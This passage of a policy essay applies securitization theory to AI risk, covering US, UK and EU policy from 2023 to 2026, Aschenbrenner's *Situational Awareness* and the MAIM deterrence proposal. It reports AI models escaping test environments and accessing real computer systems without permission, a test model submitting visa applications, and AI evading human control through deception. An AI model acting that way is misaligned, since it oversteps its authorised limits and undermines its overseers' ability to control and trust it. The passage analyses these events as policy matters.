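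The statement did not name an enemy, propose a remedy, or specify whether extinction would come through misuse or loss of control. It was an attempt at macrosecuritization, with humanity as the thing to be protected, but the signatories asked only for priority, not emergency powers.

Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by intent or by accident. It covered misuse and loss of control, and expressed particular concern about cyberattacks and biotechnology. It did not mention the danger of a rival country gaining a lead in AI, as one would expect of a text that both the United States and China had to sign. The governments agreed to cooperate on research and testing but accepted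 no binding limits. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week.

President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to report on the training of their largest models and share the results of safety tests. The order's definition of a dangerous model listed three abilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The order was a successful securitization by the looser tests, because the president had used a wartime economic power on a danger that included loss of control.

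### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden's national-security memorandum on AI of 24 October 2024 covered all three dangers, though not equally. Its first aim was to keep the United States ahead in AI, and its second was to use AI in defence and intelligence. It directed the intelligence agencies to treat foreign spying on American AI companies as a top priority, and told other departments to speed up visas for AI specialists and the construction of data centres. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had combined similar concerns that June in his essay series *Situational Awareness*.

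The memorandum made the US AI Safety Institute the industry's main contact for testing. Within 180 days, the institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models (the most capable of their time) before their release. Testers would check whether a model could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the development of other models that could. A separate framework forbade agencies to remove humans from decisions about nuclear weapons.

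The policy again treated the United States and its allies as the thing to be protected. The testing programme was meant to protect the country and its lead in AI, and the danger that the 2023 signatories had described as a threat to humanity was now one item in it.

### New names for the institutes, and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The two safety institutes kept going under new names.

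Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said it would protect the citizens of Britain and its allies from those who would use AI against them, which describes misuse. But he also said that the institute's work would not change, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. Despite its new name, the institute still worked on dangers other than misuse.

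The American change went further. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name without adding "security". Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test models for what he called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies, so it would now be protecting the industry whose products it tested.

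The administration set out its wider policy in July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan's premise was that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The administration saw a Chinese lead as the threat, and domestic rules mattered chiefly because they might help bring one about. When the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarizes the plan, it mentions only the removal of "onerous regulations" that held back American leadership.

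The plan directed CAISI to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It also called for better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen, and for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, on the grounds that armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable systems. The plan still covered loss of control, but as a reliability problem for military users, not as a danger to everyone else. It also ordered the removal of references to climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risk.

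### What governments mean by "safety"

Renaming "safety" as "security" matters less if governments never meant the same thing by "safety". *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) examines whether they did, using official texts from the EU, the United States and China dated 2023 to 2025. These include the EU's AI Act, Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

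Guo and Zhang turned each set of texts into a network of terms. A program moved a window of 15 words or fixed phrases along the text and recorded which terms appeared together. It scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means that two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means that they always appear together. In the EU texts, for example, "safety" appears in 1,626 windows and "health" in 975. They appear together in 715 windows, compared with roughly 210 expected by chance, which gives a score of 0.517. The program removed weak links but kept some for essential terms such as "safety" if the raw count was high enough.

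A term's degree centrality is the share of other terms in the network that it is linked to. Its eigenvector centrality is high when it is linked to terms that are themselves well connected. Guo and Zhang use this second measure to find the procedures or sectors through which a government acts.

| Measure | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | "high risk" (0.367) | "risk" (0.388) | *anquan*, "safety" or "security" (0.286) |
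| Highest eigenvector centrality | "conformity assessment" (0.455), "notified body" (0.451) | "education" (0.437), "employment" (0.401) | "generative synthesis" (0.484), "labelling" (0.460) |
| Closest neighbours of "safety" (NPMI) | "health" (0.517), "security" (0.319) | "robustness" (0.383), "reliability" (0.342) | "stability" (0.242), "evaluation" (0.226) |

The word "safety" is equally well connected in all three networks, with a degree centrality of 0.286, but it is linked to different words in each. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU regulates AI as a product that, like a medical device, needs a certificate before sale. American officials regard it as a system that has to work reliably in schools, workplaces or banks, and Chinese officials regard it as a service whose output must not disturb social order. The paper calls this "structural incommensurability", meaning that governments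 that agree on AI safety may still fail to cooperate because they are not regulating the same thing.

The European result is the firmest. In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 windows, the number that a single mention produces as the program moves through the text, so each score probably comes from one mention. The Chinese result is less firm because *anquan*, the ordinary Chinese word for both safety and security, may owe its broad meaning to the language as much as to the policy.

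The choice of documents further limits the conclusion. Guo and Zhang name only some of their texts, and none of the named texts comes from a defence ministry or an intelligence agency. The EU's AI Act exempts military and national-security uses. In the American texts, the most common term is "automated system", and "privacy" and "discrimination" also rank high. This is the vocabulary of consumer protection and civil rights. The October 2024 memorandum falls within the period, but its vocabulary is that of rivals, spies and military advantage.

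Guo and Zhang argue that their findings undermine the idea of powers competing over a single asset. But their sample left out defence texts, which might have shown that Washington and Beijing have much the same worry about each other's progress. The study is good evidence that civilian regulators mean different things by "safety", but it cannot show how defence institutions view AI.

### Misuse and military access in early 2026

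Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who decides what the military may do with AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems, and Anthropic sued in March. NOTUS described the dispute as ongoing in June.

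This dispute doesn't quite fit any of the three dangers. Amodei supported military use of AI in general and said the limits protected democratic values, soldiers and civilians. Hegseth thought the security problem was that a supplier could refuse. Meanwhile, the Pentagon widened its choice of suppliers. In May it agreed with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

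Concern about misuse then led the administration back to testing. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because it could expose vulnerabilities, and concern about the model led to a new executive order on 2 June, according to the AFP report in Aletihad's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). The order lets the government examine the most advanced models for national-security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday reported that developers can choose whether to take part.

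Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version of the order on 21 May. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (WBOC, 2026). The earlier version allowed 90 days for review and the final one 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), which quotes Politico's verdict that this was a victory for the industry. Trump's fear of losing ground to China and the companies' dislike of delay were both reasons to shorten the review, so it is hard to tell which had more effect.

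Even so, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety, told NOTUS that the order was "an immense shift" from a year in which the White House had rejected safety as a concern. Chris Fall resigned in July after three months as head of CAISI, the office that would do much of the testing. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation.

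### Jacob Coxon's resignation and the administration's reply

Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and accessed real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some tests. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at the two companies and wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

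Coxon's warning was mainly about loss of control. He expected AI systems that could hack anything and acquire power and resources, and he blamed competition for the lack of care. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he told Mills (2026), "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had given up his shares, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

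In the terms of securitization theory, Coxon was making a securitizing request, with the public as his audience. Four days later, more powerful people repeated part of it. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, a *Wall Street Journal* article by Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026), reports that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google said they would support a coordinated slowdown, and that more than 1,000 researchers had signed a statement in favour.

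Trump rejected the idea the next day. He conceded that the government could "put up guardrails", but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said the predicted harms would not happen. His main argument was that "whoever wins AI wins". PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) notes that he offered no specific rules and did not identify the negative forces. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and others in Silicon Valley said Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit groups that want government controls. Coxon denied it.

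Coxon and Trump both described a race, but Coxon thought the racing itself could kill people, wherever they lived, while Trump feared that the United States would lose. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also attributes Trump's refusal to slow AI development to competition with China, and adds that his allies considered the companies' fears overblown or self-serving. The Truthdig opinion article *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once American primacy counts as a security need, the administration can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous.

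Truthdig's argument fits what Trump said in May and September, although he does not always defend primacy on security grounds. When he set up an AI task force in October, he made a promise that was as much economic as military. He said that America would "lead the World" in a technology that many considered bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and that it would improve Americans' lives.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

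The administration responded to the alarm with a voluntary accord that Trump called "morally binding". As late as 25 September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the attitude of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Within days, Trump and six AI companies had signed the accord, which covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

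On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to chair the new task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Clayton would coordinate the government's whole response to AI, whereas in climate policy the intelligence agencies had supplied assessments to the officials who made decisions.

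The force held its first formal meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Michael was to build a system for companies to give early warning of hacks and other failures. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and that the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

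By December the force had given leading developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The force was thus asking companies for outside checks on loss of control, but had no legal power to punish any that refused.

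| Step | Danger it put first | Other dangers it covered | Referent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | A rival's lead | Misuse; loss of control as accidental escalation in war | The United States and its allies |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Extinction, cause unspecified | None | Humanity |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | None | People in all countries |
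| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Misuse | Loss of control through deception | The United States and its public |
| National-security memorandum, 2024 | A rival's lead | Misuse; loss of control as a subject for tests | The United States and its allies |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Misuse | Loss of control, in its research | Citizens of Britain and its allies |
| CAISI, 2025 | Misuse | A rival's lead; flaws in foreign AI | The United States and its AI industry |
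| AI Action Plan, 2025 | A rival's lead | Misuse; loss of control as unreliability | American economic and military power |
| Trump's executive order, June 2026 | Misuse | A rival's lead, as a reason for light rules | The United States |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | A rival's lead | Misuse; loss of control as "model control" | Americans |

No American institution in the table put loss of control first. The two texts that gave it equal or greater weight came from a nonprofit and an international summit, and neither focused on protecting a single country. Loss of control still remained in American policy as something to test for, research or report, and it became more prominent in 2026 after companies disclosed actual failures.

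### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Loss of control became a more central concern in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals on frontier AI that legislators had put forward by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws, and none has passed.

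| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use as well as release |

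Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. The June order made government review voluntary, but Schiff's bill would make it a licensing requirement.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, deals most directly with loss of control. Its tests before internal use matter because a model can escape from a company's computers before any customer sees it, as the summer's incidents showed. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed others. The act would also give CAISI, which dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, more power over AI safety than it has ever had. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the work, which would allow it to forbid AI research that runs without people.

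The three proposals would work through a civilian department, published standards and ordinary legislation. Under the Copenhagen School's strict test, this counts as politics rather than securitization, even though the government could block a product before it had harmed anyone. Hashim and colleagues see delay as the main weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The act is the only one of the three proposals with sponsors from both parties, though only one sponsor so far is a Republican.

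## The case for presenting a global risk as a national-security threat

Supporters of national-security framing doubt that ordinary legislation, such as the three bills in Congress, can deal with a global risk in time. They would present the risk chiefly as a danger to their own country so that its security institutions act on it. Those institutions already have money and authority, and they routinely prepare for events that may never happen.

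### Goodman's case for working inside the Pentagon

Sherri Goodman's argument starts from her 2007 board's view that soldiers have to act before they are certain. Live Better Magazine's *National Security and Climate Change* quotes the officers as writing that military leaders see a range of forecasts as "evidence of varying degrees of risk". If the sea at a naval base may rise by anything from 30 centimetres to a metre, a planner works out how each rise would affect the piers rather than concluding that scientists know nothing.

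The Center for Climate & Security, which Goodman helped to found, compared climate change with nuclear terrorism in *Climate and Security 101* (2012). A 2005 study for Senator Richard Lugar had given median estimates of a 10% chance of a nuclear attack within five years and 20% within ten. The Center put the likelihood of climate change at 90% to 97% and concluded that it was at least as significant a threat. But this compares the chance that climate change happens at all with the chance of a specific attack. A fair comparison would use the chance of a specific climate-related event, such as a flood that closes a major base. The board's case for preparing early does not depend on these figures.

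Security institutions may also have military reasons to pay for measures that reduce a global risk, even if their officers don't care about the risk itself. Goodman said in IGCC's *Book Talk* (2024) that eight out of ten American convoys in Iraq and Afghanistan carried fuel and water, and that roadside bombs killed soldiers driving them. General James Mattis asked to be freed from the "tether of fuel", and the armed forces began to invest in batteries, renewable power and more efficient engines. Goodman recalls in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The U.S. Military is Taking the Fight to Climate Change* that in the 1990s every faster vehicle or aircraft burned more fuel, but hybrid vehicles now offer quieter engines and better torque.

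Her political argument is similar. Most American bases are in Republican-leaning states, and no member of Congress wants to lose one, so a legislator who opposes climate policy may still vote for a sea wall to protect one. Officers also make good messengers, because conservatives are more receptive to warnings about climate change from a source they trust, such as an enlisted soldier, as the Center for Climate & Security (2020) argues. John Kerry drew on this trust in his opening statement at a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2009), where he introduced retired officers as "America's most trusted security voices". But a trusted messenger does not make the message accurate, and in the same statement Kerry cited a projection, which proved wrong, that the Arctic would have its first ice-free summer in 2013.

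The day before the 2024 election, Goodman recommended writing changes into directives because those "actually stick" even when the other side wins an election. She expected much of the Pentagon's climate work to continue whoever won. The Trump administration abandoned most of it within months, so directives gave less protection than she expected.

She also appeals to rivalry with China. In an interview with Catherine Putz, in *Threat Multiplier*, she described China as the opponent across a chessboard and climate change as a force reshaping the board. She wants the two countries to agree on emissions targets and then compete over clean energy. That competition can help, because a country that tries to outdo China in solar panels and batteries also makes it cheaper to cut emissions. In AI, rivals compete to build the source of the danger, so anyone who wants to use the rivalry has to explain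 how competing could make people safer.

### *Situational Awareness* and the value of a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an explanation in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI and was by then an AI investor, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) points out, so he stood to profit from the growth he predicted. His argument has six premises:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, will probably exist by about 2030.
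2. Whoever has it first will gain a decisive military advantage.
3. China can catch up with the United States.
4. Spies can steal a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) and the methods for building it, and private companies cannot stop them.
5. No treaty would hold, because either side could gain too much by secretly breaking it.
6. Making superintelligence safe takes time, and a country has that time only if its rivals are well behind.

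He concludes that the American government must take charge of developing superintelligence, protect it from theft, and keep the democracies far enough ahead that they can slow down without losing their lead.

The first premise depends on a feedback loop. Aschenbrenner expected AI to match human AI researchers by about 2027. Many copies of that AI could then work on their own successors and make years of progress in months.

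Aschenbrenner's essay *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the Gulf War of 1991 as a model for the military advantage that a lead in superintelligence could bring. The American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 soldiers, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead would equal more than ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would recreate the gap of 1991. The comparison depends on how much AI speeds up progress. If AI only tripled the pace, a two-year lead would equal six years of ordinary progress, and a rival might make up for that with more factories or nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects the larger effect and believes that swarms of small drones could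 disable even a rival's nuclear forces, though he concedes that nobody knows how much practical obstacles would slow this down.

He thought China could catch up by building faster and by stealing. Large data centres need a great deal of power, and in a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. A spy could also steal better methods by copying them into a notebook. According to RAND, a policy research organisation, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, having methods that are two years ahead is equivalent to having eight times as many chips.

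Aschenbrenner wrote in *Lock Down the Labs* that even Google DeepMind, perhaps the best protected developer, rated its own security at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gives some chance of withstanding attacks by the most capable states. A year later, Arnold (2025) judged in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that Chinese intelligence services were very likely targeting American AI companies, and criticised the AI Action Plan for its light touch.

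Aschenbrenner dismisses the idea of an AI treaty, asking, "How have those climate treaties gone?" He adds that climate looks like a far easier problem. A country that breaks a climate agreement gains some cheap energy, but one that secretly builds superintelligence might gain power over everyone else.

The sixth premise links national power to safety. Suppose the United States discovers a flaw in its most advanced model and needs six months to fix it. If it has a two-year lead, it can stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, the same pause would put it four months behind, so it would probably carry on despite the flaw. Aschenbrenner calls this use of a lead "cashing in". Theft would shrink the lead, so he treats it as a threat to safety as well as to American power. Once the United States was certain to win, he would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits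 and a promise of non-interference if China accepted safety rules and agreed to forgo its own superintelligence.

In *The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies will more or less voluntarily join a government-led effort, perhaps under contracts like those of aircraft makers, and that the main researchers will work in a secure location. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow, because managing superintelligence would be like "fighting a war". He also thinks a company's chief executive should not command such a system, just as one should not command a nuclear arsenal.

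Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction that the government will take over AI development whether people like it or not, and he admits that it might do the job badly. A prediction alone is no reason to speed up the takeover, but he adds that officials would need a couple of years to prepare, so starting early is better than panicking at the end. So far his political predictions have done worse than his technical ones. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and notes that Washington loosened export controls when he had expected a security crackdown. By December 2026, the government had arranged voluntary tests and a safety accord but had not created a merged national project.

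### *Superintelligence Strategy* and mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also treats AI as a matter of national security, but argues that an American attempt to win outright would end in sabotage, war or the loss of control over AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission that in 2021 wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

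Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China has a reason to stop an American superintelligence project whether or not the United States can control the result. If the United States loses control, China is in danger along with everyone else. If it keeps control, it can dominate China. The American government has the same reason to stop a Chinese project. AI projects are easy to sabotage, so each side must expect the other to disable any project that comes close to superintelligence. The researchers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

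They describe a ladder of increasingly hostile acts. A state would first spy on a rival, then secretly tamper with its training runs, then openly attack the power or cooling of a data centre with cyberweapons. Later it would use missiles, and finally it would attack unrelated targets. Building data centres underground would not help much, because it can take three to five times as long and they would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

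To keep the stalemate stable, they want governments to say in advance what they would attack, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections. They also want governments to track AI chips and restrict dangerous models, to keep both away from terrorists. They want the stalemate to be temporary. Eventually, countries could develop superintelligence together, slowly and under international supervision.

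The two plans disagree most directly about secrecy. Aschenbrenner thinks only a few dozen people need to know the details of each breakthrough, and that the government could vet and watch them. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to protect these secrets from a superpower. At most American AI companies, they write, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and expelling them would send talent abroad. They would aim only to keep models from terrorists and from insiders who want to publish them. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls the security Aschenbrenner wants unprecedented. RAND adds that methods are harder to guard than model weights, because methods exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, whose plan fails if leaks erase the lead.

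One weakness of MAIM is that a training run for superintelligence may look much like one for a consumer chatbot, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that states must be able to tell the two kinds of training run apart, and suggest inspections by AI systems that report only whether a site follows the rules. They also favor covert sabotage because it can pass for an ordinary technical fault. But sabotage deters a government only if it knows that somebody is responsible. If it blames its own software, it will repair the software and carry on.

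They deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities and say they are describing incentives that already exist. However, they do recommend that states develop more cyberweapons for use against AI projects.

### Which premises depend on China

People can accept parts of these arguments without accepting the rest. Someone who is not worried about China may still fear theft by terrorists, and someone who fears loss of control may doubt that anyone can use superintelligence as a weapon.

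| Premise | What it depends on | If loss of control is the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is near | A forecast of AI progress, whoever makes it | It holds, and the danger is more urgent |
| Superintelligence brings decisive military power | A large speed-up, and a builder who stays in control | It fails, because nobody commands the weapon |
| China can catch up | A belief about China | It matters less, though an accident could also start in China |
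| Spies can steal weights and methods | A belief about theft by anyone, including terrorists | It holds, because a thief may remove the safeguards |
| No treaty would hold | A belief that China or the United States would cheat | It weakens, because a cheat gains less |
| A lead buys time for safety | A belief that China is close behind | It holds only if the leader stops to use the time |
| Rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance | A belief about how the United States and China see each other | It holds if both governments take the danger seriously |

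The premise about theft has the widest appeal. Aschenbrenner also mentions North Korea and terrorists, and says that isolated computers are the first defence against an AI system that tries to escape. Someone who considers China harmless could therefore support much of his security advice while rejecting the government project.

His objection to treaties holds only if a government that cheated would end up with a superintelligence it could control. If both governments expected the first builder to lose control, neither would have much to gain from cheating. But one government that expected to keep control could still break the agreement, so a treaty needs both sides to believe in the danger and be able to check on each other.

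The value of a lead also depends on how hard it is to control superintelligence. Aschenbrenner writes about delays lasting months, which a two-year lead could cover. If learning to control superintelligence took ten years, the United States would use up its lead and then face the same choice between stopping and racing.

MAIM fits a fear of losing control better, because a rival has reason to intervene whether it expects the first builder to rule the world or destroy it. But the threat of sabotage applies to an obvious bid for dominance. It would not have prevented the escapes from test environments that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, which happened during routine company research. For such accidents, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on technical safeguards, mandatory testing and legal liability, much of which has to come from ordinary politics.

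### Persuading a government that dislikes regulation

A tactical argument for the national-security framing does not depend on Aschenbrenner's forecasts. In 2024 Gideon Futerman criticised Aschenbrenner and argued for treating AI as a threat to humanity instead. One commenter replied that political opposition to sensible measures was already too strong. Donald Trump looked likely to return to power, and the commenter thought his running mate, JD Vance, associated AI safety with left-wing causes. The commenter suggested that security officials might still have enough influence with Republicans to change their minds.

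Security concerns about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model brought the Trump administration back to testing in 2026, which gives this argument some support. But Trump's fear of losing the lead over China also delayed the order, and the same officials who can persuade a president to test a model can also tell him there isn't time.

The commenter wanted only to talk to security officials, not to start a government project, but admitted expecting the talks to lead more or less inevitably to one. If so, an advocate who disagrees with Aschenbrenner's conclusion cannot safely appeal to the same audience.

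### What access would have to deliver

Access to the Pentagon reduces risk only if it leads to action. In climate policy, military spending on sea walls protects bases, and more efficient engines save soldiers' lives. To reduce the global danger as well, the national-security framing would have to lead to lower emissions or help for people abroad whose harvests fail. Goodman's board asked for both in 2007.

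For AI, access to officials would have to make them less willing to take risks, and competition makes them more willing. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that some scientists feared the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. They warn that officials who fear defeat by a rival might accept a risk of 10% or more that AI escapes human control. That is over 30,000 times Compton's limit. A briefing that convinces an official that China is dangerous, but not that the technology is, could make the official more willing to accept such a risk.

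Aschenbrenner's plan depends on someone having both the power and the will to stop a training run while the United States is ahead. The lead gives no protection unless someone is willing to give up part of it, and a president who has promised to win may be unwilling to give up even a month.

MAIM would require security officials to leave their own country's most valuable data centres open to attack, which they may find harder to accept. There is a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles because each feared that a protected enemy might strike first. They reached it more than two decades after both had acquired nuclear weapons.

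## The case for keeping a global risk in ordinary politics

Daniel Deudney argued that environmentalists would regret borrowing the language of national security, first in the journal *Millennium* in 1990 and then more briefly in *The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991. He was already disputing much of what Sherri Goodman's board of retired officers would say after it first met in 2006.

He accepted that war harms the environment, as it did when American forces stripped the leaves from Vietnam's forests. But he denied that environmental harm and organised violence have enough in common for the same ideas and institutions to deal with both.

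Environmental damage and military attack are different kinds of threat. Disease, accidents and old age routinely kill people, but they are not usually called threats to national security. Deudney argued that if the term covers everything that makes life worse, it stops being useful for analysis. The two also differ in scope and source. Pollution spreads regardless of borders, and he thought it misleading to call most environmental problems international, because polluters and their victims often live in the same country.

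War and environmental damage also differ in intent. People buy weapons and plan attacks deliberately, whereas environmental damage is nearly always a side effect of something else. Citizens leave defence to armed forces that are secretive, hierarchical and centralised, and that train people to kill. But protecting the environment requires nearly everyone to change how they build houses, farm land, treat waste or design factories, and no specialised force can do that for them.

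### What the language of war brings with it

Deudney understood why campaigners wanted the national-security label. People accept great sacrifices for their country's safety, and he called the resulting urgency enviable. But he compared adopting the label to harnessing an old horse to a heavy new wagon, and advised checking the horse's temperament first.

He expected the urgency to fade. People who mobilise for a crisis soon lose patience and want it to end, but protecting the environment takes habits that last for decades. He also thought haste produces bad policy. His examples came from the energy crisis of the 1970s, when American politicians proposed a huge synthetic-fuel programme and ran a complicated system of price controls. Fuel made from coal releases more carbon dioxide than ordinary petrol, so a crash programme to end the energy crisis would have worsened climate change.

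Deudney also warned that treating pollution as a security threat could lead people to blame foreigners. National feeling depends on a line between friend and foe, but most environmental harm is harm people do to themselves. Americans who learned to see pollution as a security threat might resent deforestation in Brazil more than centuries of deforestation at home. That resentment would make treaties harder to reach, and in an extreme case a government might use a neighbour's pollution as an excuse to intervene. Deudney wanted campaigners to appeal instead to health, property values, natural beauty and concern for future generations.

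He also doubted that scarcity would lead to wars between countries. A country can usually buy oil or metal more cheaply than it can conquer the land that holds them. Two countries that build dams on a shared river could each destroy the other's, so both have a reason to keep the peace. A country ruined by environmental collapse can hardly afford to invade anyone. But he thought governments might start the resource wars they feared if they came to treat scarcity as a security threat.

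The case studies in Homer-Dixon (1994) linked scarcity mainly to violence within countries, so they gave little reason to reject Deudney's doubts about wars between countries. Barnett (2000), in *Destabilizing the Environment-Conflict Thesis*, went further than Deudney by asking whose security the argument served. He objected that Western writers expected people in poor countries to turn violent when resources ran short but rarely expected it of people in rich countries.

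CNAS published a reply to Deudney in 2009. It pointed out that military electronics need particular materials, such as indium, that often have no easy substitute. It also argued that the Iraq War had made Americans too wary of preventive war to attack a country over pollution, and declared that Jessica Tuchman Mathews had won the argument because the Pentagon now treated the environment as a security matter.

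The point about indium is fair, but a shortage of a metal is not environmental damage. Barnett complains that the literature often confuses the two because strategists already know how to think about scarce materials. The Pentagon's acceptance of Mathews's definition shows only that she persuaded officials. It doesn't refute Deudney's prediction that linking the environment to national security would do harm, since officials can adopt a harmful idea.

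### Deudney's four differences applied to AI

AI can do several kinds of harm, and only some of them resemble violence. If a hospital's diagnostic program misses tumours, patients die by accident, and the remedies are medical regulation and the courts. If a government uses AI to shut down another country's power grid, it is attacking that country with a new tool. Loss of control over an AI system falls between these cases. It may begin as a developer's mistake, but a system that then breaks into other computers acts as a hostile intruder would. It does not clearly fit either side of Deudney's contrast between a hurricane and an army.

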